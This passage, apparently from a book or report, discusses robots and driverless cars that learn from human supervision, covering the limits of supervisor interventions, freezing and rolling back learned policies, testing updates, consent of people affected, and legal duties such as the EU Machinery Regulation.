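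The differences in learning gain were too small to be meaningful, but children with either active robot discovered more correct pairings of animals and food during the game than children with the passive one.

The robot learned from the teacher in a little over three hours, carrying out roughly 1,200 actions. On its own, it used only the kinds of action she had used, with similar timing. For example, the delay between a child feeding an animal and the robot's congratulations was similar whether or not she was supervising it. However, it used the actions in different proportions. Senft and colleagues point out that they compared the robot only with a passive one, so a hand-written script or even random encouragement might have worked as well.

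The researchers had expected the teacher's workload to fall as the robot improved. She said it did, and by the later sessions she was typing notes on a laptop while supervising. But the numbers of suggestions she accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. In the third session she wrote that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions, and even after many sessions she tended to reject valid ones. The robot made suggestions so often that she couldn't always judge them in time, and the researchers propose letting teachers control how often it makes them.

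The study had only one teacher, and other teachers might come to trust the robot sooner. That would save them work but could let more mistakes through, because the robot treats silence as approval. Suppose the robot makes 50 suggestions per session, and on average one of them is inappropriate. A teacher who catches 90% of the inappropriate suggestions misses one every ten sessions. If her attention slips and she catches only half, she misses one every two sessions, and the robot may learn that the suggestion was acceptable.

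For serious actions, designers could reverse the default and have the robot wait for approval. A robot tutor can wait for permission to comment, but a robot in a corridor often has to move before anyone can answer.

### Learning from interventions

When a supervisor stops a robot and takes a different action, the recording shows both the mistake and a better alternative. This makes interventions useful training data, especially because they come from situations the robot handles badly.

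An intervention changes later behaviour only if something learns from it. In one of the Belgian drives, Tesla's system tried to overtake the same cyclist four times, and the supervising driver stopped it each time.

A lack of intervention is also ambiguous. According to Sumability, the main measure of progress for FSD 12 was the number of miles it drove without human intervention. A driver who usually exceeds the speed limit by 10 km/h is unlikely to intervene when the car does the same, so the car can score well while breaking the law. A robot in a care home could likewise score well while behaving badly if its supervisor has the same bad habits.

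A supervisor may also intervene too late or for unrelated reasons. If a nurse stops the robot because she needs to get past with a bed, the robot shouldn't conclude that its route was wrong. Asking her for a brief reason would help, but it would also add to her work.

### Freezing, rolling back and testing

Engineers can prevent a robot from learning new mistakes while it works by freezing its policy. The robot still records what happens, but its behaviour stays the same until the engineers release a new version. Senft and colleagues' autonomous robot worked with a policy it had learned earlier, and the first greeting robot in Osaka trained only between sessions. A frozen robot is easier to test and more predictable for residents, but it keeps following outdated norms until the next update.

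If an update goes wrong, the engineers can restore the previous version, provided they kept it. They also have to find and remove the data that taught the robot the mistake, or the next round of training may bring it back. Restoring the old software doesn't undo the effects of the robot's bad behavior on people. Senft and colleagues note that when people lose trust in a robot because it behaves badly, the relationship often can't recover. Residents who have started to avoid the lounge may stay away even after the robot's earlier behavior is restored.

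Testing each update before release is therefore better than relying on a rollback, but tests can miss rare mistakes. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles and updated their software to fix the problem. The school district, which had documented 23 incidents by late January, said the violations continued after the update. A care home's unwritten rules would be harder to test, because the rule about school buses is explicit and cameras on the buses recorded the violations.

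A short test isn't enough to show that an update worked. If an updated vehicle still broke the rule once in 1,000 encounters, it would get through 300 test encounters without a violation 74% of the time. Engineers also have to repeat the older tests, because a policy that learns to stop for buses may get worse at something else.

### Consent to being part of an experiment

A robot that explores among people is experimenting on them. In a 2016 paper, *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues raised this issue for systems that run experiments automatically. A researcher can describe a single planned experiment to an ethics board beforehand, but a system that keeps choosing its own trials may run many that no person has reviewed. Some groups may also bear more of the risk than others.

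Researchers have handled consent in different ways. Parents gave consent for the children in Senft and colleagues' study. In the Osaka mall, Fraune and colleagues put up a large sign about the recording and asked for consent only from people who took a survey. The ethics board accepted this because the mall was a public place. At the museum in Bonn, visitors pressed a buzzer before the robot spoke to them.

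None of these methods fits a care home well. Shoppers can walk round a robot, but residents live where it works, and some may have dementia and be unable to give informed consent. Residents who agree to have a robot in the building haven't necessarily agreed to let it try unfamiliar behaviour. They could decide on each separately, and the robot could use only behaviour already known to be acceptable with those who refuse the unfamiliar kind. But it would have to recognise those residents, and some may object to that too.

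### Legal duties

A sanction for a driverless car has to reach someone who can change the car's behaviour. When police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn, there was no driver to cite. Under the rules described in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), police can issue a notice to the manufacturer from 1 July 2026. The manufacturer is responsible for correcting the vehicle's behaviour, and the state's motor vehicle department reviews the incident. Many other places still have no clear way to penalise such violations, according to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*. Parking tickets are simpler because they go to the registered owner. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024.

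The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which continue to change after their sale. Learning must not alter a machine's safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, and the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement. A care robot could therefore learn a new route through the lounge, but not to enter bedrooms that the manufacturer had excluded.

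Manufacturers must make it possible to correct such a machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data available for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years, which would help investigators find which update introduced a fault. An outside body must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions.

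The regulation also covers some social behaviour. Designers must consider the psychological stress that working near a machine can cause, and a self-evolving machine should respond to people appropriately and make its planned actions clear to its operators. Because these are health and safety rules, they would apply to a robot that frightened residents by coming up fast behind them, but probably not to one that had learned to greet men before women.
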